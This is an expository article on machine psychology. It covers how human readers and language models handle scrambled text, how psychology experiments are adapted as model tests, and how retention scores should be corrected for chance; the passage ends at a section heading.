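# Testing language models with psychology experiments: task completion, perception and comprehension of damaged text

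## How people read jumbled words and how models receive them

Machine psychology is the study of AI models through experiments like those psychologists run on people. Its usual subjects are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The researcher gives a model a task, varies one feature of the task and records how the answers change.

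In some of these experiments, the experimenter scrambles or corrupts the letters of a question and gives the result to a model. Some tests score only whether the model still gets the answer right. Others require it to tell damaged text from intact text, write out the original, or give an answer that depends on what the text meant. A fluent reader of an intact page does all of these things together, but research on human readers, which is decades older than the research on models, suggests that a reader can do some of them without the others.

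### The "Cambridge" email

Typoglycemia is the popular name for people's ability, within limits, to read words with rearranged letters. The name comes from the internet, not from psychology. The best-known demonstration is an email that circulated in September 2003. Its jumbled text credited a researcher at Cambridge University with discovering that "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are", provided the first and last letters stay in place. The email's explanation was that the mind reads each word as a whole.

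A journalist looking for the study contacted the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. Matt Davis, a researcher there, knew of no such study in the city and traced it to a doctoral thesis from the University of Nottingham. *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition* (Rawlinson, 1976) described some 16 experiments on adults and children, or about 36 counting the parts separately. In one design, Rawlinson kept the first two and last two letters of every word and randomly rearranged the letters between them. In another, he replaced the middle letters with x's, which removed them instead of changing their order. He concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, and that they can recognize a word from enough of the right letters even when those letters are out of order.

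Journals turned down Rawlinson's papers on the main findings. He later described the thesis in a letter to *New Scientist*, which Sanchez (2003), in *Letter-order Study*, dates to 29 May 1999. He recalled that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one rapid reader had noticed only four or five errors in a full A4 page of muddled text. Sanchez, who had asked fellow linguists for the email's source, also mentioned a 1958 study in which Jerome Bruner and D. A. O'Dowd reportedly found that swapping letters at the ends of words caused more trouble than moving letters in the middle.

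The email overstated a real finding, and its own text was an easy example. Davis analysed its sentence about the rest of the word being a total mess. Eight of the 15 words are intact, because the rule cannot change words of three letters or fewer. Many of these are words like "the", "be" and "you", which carry the grammar and help readers predict what comes next. The longer words mostly have neighbouring letters swapped, which makes them easier to read ("porbelm" is easier than "pborlem"). They also sound roughly like the originals, and none spells a different word. Davis then applied the same rule to sentences from that week's news. One began "A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", which most people will need a moment to read as "A doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient".

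Pairs such as "salt" and "slat" are a further problem for the rule because they differ only in the order of their middle letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) found that such words are relatively rare in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and often appear in contexts that make the meaning clear, so they cause little difficulty in practice. The difficulty of jumbled text more likely depends on how far the letters have moved and how predictable the sentence is.

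### What jumbling costs a reader

*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) reports the standard measurement of how people read jumbled words. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. The experimenters swapped letters in every content word longer than four letters, about 40% of all the words, and varied the position of the swap within the word.

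| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Fixations per sentence | Share of fixations going backwards | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | could not solve the problem | 255 | 10.4 | 15.0% | 236 ms |
| Internal | cuold not slove the probelm | 227 | 11.4 | 17.6% | 244 ms |
| End | coudl not sloev the problme | 189 | 12.6 | 17.5% | 246 ms |
| Beginning | oculd not oslve the rpoblem | 163 | 13.0 | 21.5% | 259 ms |

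Swapping letters inside a word reduced reading speed by 11%, compared with 26% at the end and 36% at the beginning. Even internal swaps, which were harmless according to the email, made readers fixate (pause their eyes on one spot) more often and for longer. Rayner and colleagues consider these figures underestimates because more than half the words in each sentence were intact. Internal swaps disrupt reading more when they cross the boundary between two parts of a word ("susnhine") than when they don't ("sunhsine").

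Comprehension questions followed 30% of the sentences, and the students answered them with high accuracy. Yet half of the students said they had not understood a few words. A reader can answer a question about a sentence without identifying every word in it, so a good score is weak evidence that the reader recovered the whole text.

Replacing letters slows reading far more than moving them. In a 1975 experiment summarised by Rayner and colleagues, reading time tripled when unlike letters replaced internal ones ("prkylem" for "problem") and quadrupled when they replaced initial ones ("fyoblem"). The worst transposition in the table lengthens reading time by a little over half. This suggests that readers don't simply guess words from context, because the presence of the right letters should then matter much less.

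Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, ran a similar experiment on 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 and over. The readers answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly on average, and did no worse on jumbled sentences than on normal ones. Afterwards they went through the sentences again and circled any word they did not understand. Thirty-one of the 40 circled no jumbled words and nobody circled more than two, although they circled about nine in ten of the random strings, such as "eoynam", that the experimenters had mixed in. These results are better than the Durham students', perhaps because these readers were seeing the sentences for a second time. Every type of swap still slowed their reading. The same happened in a second experiment with new volunteers, in which the display corrected each jumbled word as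 soon as the reader's eye had moved past it. Part of the slowdown must therefore occur when the reader first sees the word, before any rereading.

### Reading as a best guess from noisy evidence

*Reading through a noisy channel* (Norris and Kinoshita, 2012) proposes an explanation for why people read jumbled words well, but less easily than intact ones. It treats early vision as a noisy channel, meaning a line that delivers a message with errors. For a fraction of a second, the reader is unsure which letters are on the page, what order they come in, and whether a given letter is there at all. Evidence builds up over time, and a fast reader stops as soon as there is enough to settle on a word.

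The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *The 'Cambridge email'*, a later version of Davis's page that also lists Norris as a contact, gives the example of a reader who knows that a word contains R, E, A and D but not whether the order is "read" or "raed". Only "read" is an English word, so the reader doesn't need to wait for more evidence. (The page concedes that this is a simplification, because readers almost certainly learn something about the order before they have identified all the letters.) Norris and Kinoshita built a computer model on this principle. Given the jumbled email, it produces the correct English text. It also classifies "raed" as not a proper word, and it reproduces data from experiments in English, French and Dutch in which volunteers decide whether a string of letters is a word. On this account, the model can do both because picking the likeliest word takes less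 evidence than confirming that its spelling is exact.

Some reading researchers don't accept the account, as its proponents acknowledge. In CU Boulder's *Sramcbled wrods*, the linguist Karen Stollznow gives more weight to a word's overall shape and to prediction from context. A 2003 experiment by Denis Pelli and colleagues provides evidence against the role of word shape. They showed people very faint print and found that their success with whole words was explained entirely by their success with single letters. Context clearly helps whichever view is right.

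The human studies have measured whether readers understand jumbled text, whether they notice the damage, and how hard they have to work. There is strong evidence that readers can understand jumbled text even when it takes more effort to read. Both eye-tracking studies found slower reading alongside accurate answers, and Warrington and colleagues found no loss of comprehension at all. The evidence that readers can miss the damage is weaker. Rawlinson's rapid reader is a single case, which he reported 23 years after the thesis. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit says that people are quite often unaware of such misspellings, but Rayner and colleagues did not report how many their students spotted, and Warrington and colleagues had warned their volunteers that some letters might be mixed up. Experiments with strings shown too briefly for people to see consciously provide some indirect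 support. In one of these, "jugde" sped up responses to "court", which suggests that a misspelled word can call up its meaning without the reader registering either the misspelling or the word itself.

### What a model receives

A human reader of "doctro" sees six familiar letters, four of them in their usual places. Most language models receive numbers instead of letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number from a fixed list. In many current systems this list has more than a hundred thousand entries. For each number, the model looks up a long row of values that it learned in training, and all its later computation starts from those rows.

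*TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects a model's behaviour, gives an example from mBERT, a multilingual model that Google released in 2018. The word "doctor" is in mBERT's vocabulary, so the model receives it as a single token. Swapping the last two letters gives "doctro", which is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into "doc" and "##tro", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The model no longer receives the token whose use in sentences it had learned. It receives a short word with its own uses and a fragment that could belong to many unrelated words.

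Token numbers do not reflect the resemblance between a jumbled word and the original. *Say Anything but This* (2026) shows this with a word whose spelling stays the same. In the tokenizer it describes, "unbelievable" as a single token has the number 66917, while the same word split into "un", "bel" and "ievable" has the numbers 602, 8145 and 179086. The two versions look identical on the screen, but the model starts from entirely different rows of values. When the letters also change order, the input has even less in common with the original, and the model can connect the two only through what it learned in training about how its tokens are spelled.

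How much a typo disrupts the input depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one changed character can split a familiar word into several tokens, while tokenizers that use smaller pieces throughout split damaged and intact text more consistently. A few models have no tokenizer and read text byte by byte. For them, the swap in "doctro" changes two of the six positions, which is much closer to what a human reader sees.

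Jumbling a word's letters mainly disrupts its form, at least when the first and last letters stay in place. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* trained three versions of BERT, an earlier Google model: one on clean text, one on text with the inner letters of each word reordered, and one on text with all the letters reordered. Both models trained on jumbled text came close to the one trained on clean text. Reordering the inner letters preserved most of the information, and longer training could make up more of the difference, but reordering all the letters lost some information permanently. A model can therefore read jumbled words in principle, but it is harder to say how one that learned almost entirely from normal spelling handles a word like "doctro".

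Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, doubted that a model that receives words in fragments could recognise scrambled words at all, and were surprised by how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, restored them. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds that many newer models also keep much of their performance when nearly every word is scrambled, so they must be recovering the words from the fragments somewhere between input and answer.

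Comparisons between people and models need care because the damage to the text often differs. Rayner and colleagues swapped letters in two words out of five. In their hardest condition, Cao and colleagues shuffled all the letters of every word, so that "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". The human reading speeds above don't show how fast people read text in that state. The measures differ too. Researchers usually score a model only on whether its output was right, but the difficulty for human readers showed up in reading time, not accuracy.

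Many experiments on models take an existing set of questions, damage the wording and compare the scores before and after. *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a study of model psychology based on typoglycemia, used five such sets, three of which matter most for what follows. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems with numerical answers, so random guessing scores almost zero. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about short passages, so random guessing gets about half of them right. CommonsenseQA has questions about everyday knowledge with five choices each, so random guessing gets about one in five right.

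## The argument for borrowing experiments from psychology

A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key, such as GSM8K or BoolQ. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track their progress. The argument for also giving models experiments from psychology has three premises:

1. A benchmark score shows how often a model was right, but not how it reached its answers.
2. Psychologists can't observe thinking directly either, and they have developed experiments that infer it from behaviour.
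3. Many of these experiments consist entirely of text, so researchers can give them to a language model.

If all of this is true, the experiments can show things about a model that its scores do not. *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument at length and proposes the field's name. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) had already tried the approach on that model, which OpenAI introduced in 2020.

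### What a score leaves out

Many popular benchmarks contain accidental patterns that point to the correct answer, as Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) note in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary on the GPT-3 study. A model that uses these patterns can score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Two models can also get the same score by behaving in opposite ways. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models seven experiments on learning and decision-making, and measured how each model behaved as well as how well it performed. In one experiment, the player inflates an imaginary balloon, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it bursts. LLaMA-2-70 and LLaMA-2-70-chat, two versions of the same Meta model, performed equally well but were at opposite extremes of risk-taking.

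A score describes a model's performance on one set of questions, but someone choosing a model for a job also needs to know how it will handle new material. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that knowing how a model works helps predict this, including where it will fail. Suppose one model answers a scrambled question by recovering all its words, and another guesses from the few words still intact. They may get the same score, but the second will fail when the answer depends on a scrambled word.

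Scores are sometimes a fair guide to strategy. In two of the *CogBench* experiments, the models that scored well also tended to have the ability being studied, such as planning ahead. The researchers could establish this only by measuring the ability separately.

### Inferring a process from a contrast

Experimental psychologists typically compare responses to stimuli that differ in one respect. Hagendorff and colleagues describe starting from a hypothesis that the model will respond one way if it has a certain ability and another way if it doesn't. For example, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, compared how strongly one word called up another in closely related pairs ("lime" and "lemon"), loosely related pairs ("sour" and "lemon") and unrelated pairs ("tourist" and "lemon"). The effect was strongest for closely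 related pairs, as it is in people, but similarity of meaning predicted its strength better in GPT-3 than in people.

Binz and Schulz used a more elaborate contrast called the horizon task. The player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with uncertain payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and in some games these reveal three payouts from one machine but only one from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six. Learning about the less familiar machine is useful only if more choices remain, so a player who explores deliberately will pick it more often with six choices left than with one.

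People do this, but GPT-3 did not. It mostly stuck with whichever machine had paid more so far, with some random variation. It still beat people over the whole experiment, with an average regret (the expected payout lost by not choosing the better machine) of 2.72, compared with 3.24 for people. The score alone would not have revealed this difference in strategy. Coda-Forno and colleagues later found that six of the seven well-known models they examined most closely beat people on this task, but none of the seven explored in a human-like way.

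Comparing two conditions can also show that a model succeeded by luck. In another of Binz and Schulz's experiments, GPT-3 read about 20 wine casks that might contain substances A, B and C. In one condition, the text explained that A causes both B and C. Finding B in a cask is then a reason to expect C, because A is probably there too, but adding B yourself is not. GPT-3's predictions mostly reflected this difference. In the other condition, B causes A, which causes C, so finding B and adding it should lead to the same prediction. GPT-3 made the same predictions as in the first condition, so it had apparently ignored the causal explanation both times. Binz and Schulz concluded that its earlier success was probably an accident.

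Researchers can study a model's internal computations directly, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and can alter those computations to see what changes. Psychologists can rarely do this with a human brain, so one objection to borrowing their experiments is that researchers don't need to infer what happens inside a model from its behaviour. Hagendorff and colleagues reply that behaviour is what users encounter, and that it is often too complex to predict from what researchers know about the internals. Behavioural methods also work on models of any size and on models whose developers keep the internals secret.

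These are good reasons to study models' behaviour, but doing so doesn't replace studying their internal workings. *Unable to Forget* (2025), a study of memory in language models, treats the two methods as complementary. Hsiao (2026) argues in *Comparability between AI and human cognition* that different AI systems may need different methods.

Shiffrin and Mitchell welcomed the GPT-3 study but pointed out that it did not explain why the model succeeded and failed when it did. They found this understandable, since psychologists have run such experiments on people for over a century and still have a long way to go. In general, a contrast is better at ruling out an explanation than at identifying the right one. The horizon task, for example, provides good evidence that GPT-3 did not explore deliberately, but much weaker evidence about what it computed instead.

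Others question whether experiments designed for people are the right place to start. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, wrote that the approach needs to extend beyond human biases. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, argue that to understand a language model, researchers need to consider the problem it learned to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. Researchers can still use methods from cognitive science to do this. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) describes one called rational analysis, in which researchers work out the ideal solution to a problem and compare it with what a person or a model does. For a model, that problem can come from its training instead of from human psychology.

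### Turning a human experiment into a prompt

Some experiments, such as those that track pupil size, do not transfer to a language model. Even text-based experiments can go wrong, as Binz and Schulz found when they gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems as short scenarios. It answered six correctly, and they classified all twelve answers as human-like. This standard was generous because it counted any correct answer as human-like, even on problems that most people get wrong.

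One of these was a card problem. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, though most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose A and 7. When the researchers listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. The order of the cards would not affect someone who had worked out the answer from the rule.

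Other small changes had similar effects. Given a problem in which 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green, GPT-3 put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%. A well-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball that costs a dollar less than a bat. GPT-3 gave the common wrong answer of 10 cents, both to this puzzle and to a nonsensical version in which the bat costs a dollar more than the bat.

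The original problems are famous, so GPT-3's training data probably included them, and the model may have been repeating familiar answers. Hagendorff and colleagues consider reusing published wording a significant flaw in many such studies. But the changes that cast doubt on GPT-3's answers were themselves controlled contrasts. Reordering the cards doesn't change the problem's logic, so a change in the answer is evidence about how the model reached it. This supports using the method behind the old experiments without copying them word for word.

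Binz and Schulz avoided the memory problem in their other experiments, including the horizon task, by generating new problems automatically. But when they reworded the task to replace the slot machines with investment funds, GPT-3 shifted toward choosing the option it had been shown more often.

These results come from an old model. In 2024, Hagendorff and colleagues cited several studies in which human-like biases common in earlier models had largely disappeared from newer ones. They suggest that the test problems may have become too easy, or that the models may have seen them in training.

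de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six openly available models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families on memory and executive function. Executive function is the psychologists' term for the control of attention and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. The human figures come from earlier studies.

| Task | What the participant does | People | Models |
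|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting | Infers a sorting rule from feedback and adapts when it changes | 70–80% correct | 27–44% correct |
| Flanker | Responds to the middle letter of a string when the letters around it call for a different response | 93–96% correct | About 40–60% correct |
| Forward digit span | Repeats a list of digits | 7 digits | Over 50 digits |
| Backward digit span | Repeats a list of digits in reverse | 5 digits | 11–20 digits for most models |
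| False memory | Says whether a word was on a list of words with related meanings | 30% correct when a closely related word was missing from the list | 68–100% correct |

There are problems with concluding from these results that the models had excellent memory and poor control. A model that repeats digits still has the whole list in its input, while a person has to remember it, and de Langis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two kinds of memory is inherently flawed. On the flanker task, which has only two possible responses, the models scored about as well as random guessing. They may have been unable to ignore the surrounding letters, but de Langis and colleagues note that the models may also have had trouble identifying the middle of a string.

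The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering. Their reason was that people doing these tasks have to respond quickly, to prevent deliberation. Leaving these models out makes the comparison with people fairer, but the results don't show how well a model can do when it can reason at length.

Wording affected the results here too. The study used 30 versions of the instructions and layout for each task, and the choice of version could change which model scored higher. If Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by at least ten percentage points on one version, there was a 16% chance that another version would reverse their order by at least as much. de Langis and colleagues therefore treat any single experiment as weak evidence and look for agreement between different ones. Tests of memory, for example, can give conflicting results. Digit span suggests that a model's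 memory is close to perfect, but *Unable to Forget* tested recall when earlier information interferes with later information, and the models' accuracy fell almost to zero as the interference grew.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest project of this kind so far. It converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a standard format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments concern everyday judgments, such as who is to blame for an accident. Many have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how closely each model's average responses followed people's, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). For comparison, they estimated how closely different groups of people's responses agree.

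| Type of experiment | Average of all models | Best model | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models matched people more closely, but progress was much slower than on benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, where the same models had nearly reached the maximum score.

The researchers also checked several other explanations for the gap. Converting an experiment into a new format could have distorted it, so they ran 15 of the converted experiments on 521 new participants. The new responses matched the original human data at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. There is also little sign that the models differed from people by reasoning better. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, which was not a statistically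 significant difference. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its responses did not match people's significantly better when its guess was closer to the right title.

*CogGym* shows that researchers can convert human experiments faithfully and in large numbers. It explains less about how models arrive at their responses, because its main result is itself a score. For instance, a match of 0.59 does not show whether a model judged intentions correctly but misjudged causes. Wu and colleagues recognise this and note that many of the original experiments contain contrasts that would support a finer analysis. Their format also can't yet handle experiments in which each step depends on the participant's last response, such as the horizon task. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), from November, focuses on interactive environments.

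### Do the tests belong to different schools of psychology?

Behavioural psychology, which dominated in the United States for much of the first half of the twentieth century, studies how responses depend on stimuli and on the rewards or punishments that follow. Its strictest proponents refused to explain behaviour by mental processes that nobody could observe. Cognitive psychology, which largely displaced it from the 1950s onwards, explains behaviour by such processes, including memory, attention and word recognition, but its evidence is still mostly behaviour. For example, the eye-tracking studies of jumbled words used eye movements to infer how people identify words.

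Using methods from behavioural psychology, researchers can describe a language model without assuming anything about its internals, by changing the input systematically and recording what happens to the output. Cognitive psychology adds competing accounts of the process in between, and comparisons between conditions for which those accounts predict different responses.

Yu and colleagues assign their tests of scrambled text to these two schools. Their completion tests give a model a damaged question and score only whether it does the original task correctly, such as solving the mathematics problem. They describe these as tests of behavioural performance, inspired by behavioural psychology. Their perception tests ask the model to restore the text, summarise it or translate it. They see these as tests of perception and understanding, inspired by cognitive psychology. (Perception here means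 registering what the input contains, and does not imply senses or conscious experience.)

This division is hard to defend, because in both cases the researchers observe the text that the model produces. A corrected sentence is behaviour, just as the answer to a sum is. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives*, a paper on how AI systems might interpret people, points out that behaviour is rarely if ever a direct measurement of a cognitive process. That applies to perception tests too. Yu and colleagues also write that completion tests reflect a model's ability to comprehend scrambled instructions, which is already a cognitive interpretation.

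Whether an experiment belongs to cognitive psychology depends more on its design than on the task. A single score for restoring damaged text, with nothing to compare it to, is only a benchmark result. Yu and colleagues moved letters at the beginning, middle or end of words and compared the scores. If a model's mathematics scores fall more with one kind of damage than with another, the difference is evidence about how the model identifies words, even though the test measures task completion.

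The real difference between the tests is in what they require of the model:

- A completion test requires only as much of the text as the answer depends on, which may be very little for a yes/no question.
- A restoration test requires the original wording, but a model might be able to supply some of it by correcting the spelling of one word at a time.
- Summaries and translations depend more on what the text means. This brings them closer to a comprehension test, which a model can pass only by using the meaning of the input.

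Yu and colleagues' perception tests do not include a detection test, which would ask whether the model can tell damaged text from intact text.

*Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar difficulty with its perception test. It adapts the oddball experiment, in which researchers typically record how a person's brain responds to a rare tone among many identical ones, and the person doesn't have to say anything. In the version for language models, seven short sentences share a topic and one does not, and the model comments freely on them. The score depends on whether the comments pick up on the odd sentence, so a model that registered it but didn't mention it would score no better than one that missed it.

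### Questionnaires and simulated participants

Some researchers give models psychological questionnaires designed for people, such as personality tests. The model then describes itself instead of performing a task that researchers can observe. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that the reliability of such self-reports is questionable in both people and models. A model's answers about its personality or moral views can change so much with the prompt that other researchers use different prompts to imitate different groups of people. Hagendorff and colleagues would therefore treat a questionnaire result as a fact about the model under a particular prompt, not as a general trait.

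*AI Psychometrics* (2026) tests whether models' answers to questionnaires meet the standards that psychologists apply to people's answers. One standard is predictive validity, which means that a test forecasts the outcomes it is supposed to. Experiments need this kind of check too. People's risk-taking in the balloon game is related to the risky behaviour they report in real life, but Coda-Forno and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that the *CogBench* tasks predict how language models behave outside the laboratory.

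Other researchers use models as stand-ins for human participants, a practice known as silicon sampling. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024), a review of research that uses language models to study cognition, distinguishes this practice from studying the models themselves and from using them as computational models of human thought. After the GPT-3 study, which examined the model itself, Binz turned to using language models to study people. He told The New York Times (2025) that he aimed to understand "the human mind as a whole".

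The same experiment can serve both purposes, and *CogGym* is meant to, but the results mean different things depending on the purpose. When a model is used to simulate a participant, any departure from human behaviour is an error. GPT-3's failure to explore in the horizon task would therefore make it a poor substitute for a human player. For Binz and Schulz, who were studying how GPT-3 makes decisions, that failure was one of the main findings.

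## Task completion: doing the original job on damaged text

Because a completion test scores only whether the model still does the original task, researchers can build one from any question set that has an answer key:

1. They record the model's score on the intact questions.
2. They apply a damaging function, which is a rule for altering text, such as "reorder the inner letters of every word".
3. They give the model the damaged questions and the same task as before.
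4. They score its answers against the original answer key.
5. They divide the score on damaged questions by the score on intact ones, which gives the retention ratio. A model that scores 80% on intact questions and 60% on damaged ones has a retention ratio of 75%.

A damaging function can reorder, insert or delete letters, words or sentences. The table shows each combination applied to a short problem: "The shop had nine lamps. It sold two." The question is how many lamps are left.

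| | Reorder | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Teh sohp hda nnie lmaps. It slod tow. | Thek shrop hadd ninme lamups. Itz sovld twoe. | Th shp hd nne lmps. I sld to. |
| Words | Lamps had the nine shop. Two it sold. | The shop window had nine very lamps. It often sold two. | The shop had lamps. Sold two. |
| Sentences | It sold two. The shop had nine lamps. | The shop had nine lamps. Rain fell all day. It sold two. | It sold two. |

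Some of these changes do much more harm than others. Reordering the two sentences leaves every fact in place, but deleting the word "nine" makes the question impossible to answer. Damage to letters usually falls in between, although it can produce a different word, as when "two" becomes "tow" or "to". Researchers also substitute one letter for another, and some insert invisible characters.

### Choices that affect the score

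A prompt usually contains instructions ("answer yes or no") and a question, and it may include a passage to read and a list of possible answers. If researchers damage the instructions, a model can understand the question and still be marked wrong for answering in the wrong form. Yu and colleagues' study of typoglycemia is inconsistent about whether the instructions were damaged. One of its formulas applies the damage to both the instructions and the question, and another leaves the instructions intact. In their question-answering test, Cao and colleagues damaged only the passage, so the instructions and the question stayed intact.

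Cao and colleagues also left numbers written in digits unchanged. Most scrambled words have only one plausible original, as *Typoglycemia under the Hood* found for words with reordered inner letters. But if 48 becomes 84, the result is still a valid number, and usually nothing else in the problem reveals the change. A model or person that solves the altered problem correctly will get a different answer from the one in the key and lose the mark.

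The grading can also distort the result. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* describes an experiment that tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, with typos added. As the typo rate rose to 16%, the accuracy of Opus, a large model, fell by 9%, but that of Haiku, a smaller one, rose by 22%. Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased, and its scores on two other question sets fell. Both findings count against the explanation the experimenters first considered, that harder text made Haiku try harder, much as people sometimes remember more of what they read in a difficult font.

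The cause was the grading program, which read only the last block of code in each answer. Haiku often wrote several blocks. With more typos, it switched to a single block about 20% of the time, so the program was more likely to find the right code. When the experimenters checked every block, the improvement disappeared. The same kind of error could make a model look worse on damaged text, and researchers are less likely to investigate a result they expected.

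### Retention and the chance floor

Yu and colleagues gave their completion tests to eight models. With scrambled text, the models retained on average 67.8% of their intact-text score on GSM8K, 81.7% on CommonsenseQA and 95.6% on BoolQ. The researchers concluded that scrambling harms performance more on complex logical tasks, such as mathematics, than on simpler ones.

These percentages are not directly comparable because each question set has a different chance floor, which is the score a model could get without using the damaged text. The floor is close to zero on GSM8K and about 20% on CommonsenseQA. On BoolQ, random guessing would score 50%, but always answering "yes" would score about 62% because "yes" is the correct answer that often. A model that understood nothing could therefore appear to retain most of its score on BoolQ.

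There is a simple way to correct for this. Suppose that a model handles some share of the damaged questions as well as it handles intact ones, and gets only the floor score on the rest. Its overall score is then:

damaged score = share × intact score + (1 − share) × floor

Rearranging this gives the share:

share = (damaged score − floor) ÷ (intact score − floor)

When the floor is zero, this is the same as the retention ratio. Otherwise, the retention ratio is too high.

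For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, scored 75.7% on intact BoolQ questions and 68.7% when Yu and colleagues fully scrambled them, a retention ratio of 91%. Correcting for a floor of 62% gives (68.7 − 62) ÷ (75.7 − 62), or 49%, so the model lost about half of the advantage it got from reading the text.

The corrected figure is sensitive to the choice of floor because Gemma-2-2B started only 13.7 points above the floor. If the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't read a question, the right floor would be 50% and the corrected retention would be 73%. The retention ratio of 91% is too high with either floor.

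The claim about logical tasks probably still holds in Yu and colleagues' data after this correction, but the difference shrinks. The average loss on BoolQ was 4.4% of the intact score. If the eight models averaged 85% on intact BoolQ questions, for instance, the corrected loss would be about 16% and retention would be 84%. If they averaged 75% on intact CommonsenseQA questions, retention there would fall from 82% to 75%. GSM8K would stay at 68%, so the gap between BoolQ and GSM8K would shrink from 28 points to about 16. BoolQ retention would fall below GSM8K's only if the models averaged under about 72% on intact BoolQ questions, and even Gemma-2-2B did better than that.

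Scrambling can lower scores more in mathematics than on other tasks even if it doesn't affect the model's reasoning. A word problem usually depends on several details, and misreading any of them leads to a wrong answer. If a model recovers each necessary detail 95% of the time, it will have everything it needs for 95% of questions that depend on one detail, but for only 77% of questions that depend on five.

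### Measuring the floor with random letters

Cao and colleagues measured the floor instead of calculating it. They took news quiz questions from March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, each with a short passage that contained the answer. After removing the questions whose passages were not informative enough, they had 346. They left the question and the answer choices intact and prepared three versions of the passage: the original, a scrambled one, and one in which random letters replaced the letters of every word that could be scrambled. They then calculated what they call the relative performance gain:

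(score with scrambled passage − score with random letters) ÷ (score with original passage − score with random letters)

The formula is the same as before, but the floor now includes everything the model can work out without reading the passage. One question was who won the 2023 Masters golf tournament, with Phil Mickelson, Jon Rahm, Tiger Woods and Scottie Scheffler as the options. A model with some knowledge of golf might do better than one in four on such questions without the passage. The random-letter version includes that knowledge in the floor, so it does not count as reading.

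By this measure, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of its performance when Cao and colleagues shuffled all the letters of every word in the passage. The other leading models of 2023 came close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but fell well behind under heavier scrambling. Cao and colleagues also asked the models to restore the scrambled sentences. They added the question-answering test partly because restoration is an unusual request, and a model that fails at it may have misunderstood the instructions.

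They then tried two more question sets, including DREAM, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday dialogues. The dialogues are longer than the news passages, and the gap between GPT-4 and the other models was wider. Damaged text hurt performance more on questions that required arithmetic than on other kinds, even for GPT-4, which seems to support Yu and colleagues' claim about logical tasks.

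Results on the other set, AQuA-RAT, suggest the opposite. It contains algebra problems with five answer choices each. The researchers scrambled the words but not the digits. The figures below come from prompts that began with a few unscrambled worked examples, and the last column uses a floor of 20%.

| Model | Intact problems | All words scrambled | Retention ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
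| GPT-4 | 66.9% | 64.2% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.8% | 29.9% | 57% | 30% |
| text-davinci-003 | 46.9% | 26.8% | 57% | 25% |

GPT-4 lost very little on the AQuA-RAT problems, even though they take several steps of reasoning. It may have seen some of them in training, since the dataset dates from 2017. The weaker models lost most of what they had gained by reading the question, although the retention ratio of 57% doesn't show this.

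One possible reason for the difference between the two sets is that people in dialogues often give numbers as words. Cao and colleagues protected digits but not number words, and in one dialogue "ten" became "ent", which could also be a scrambled "net". They did not test whether this caused the loss on arithmetic questions.

### When the damage makes no difference

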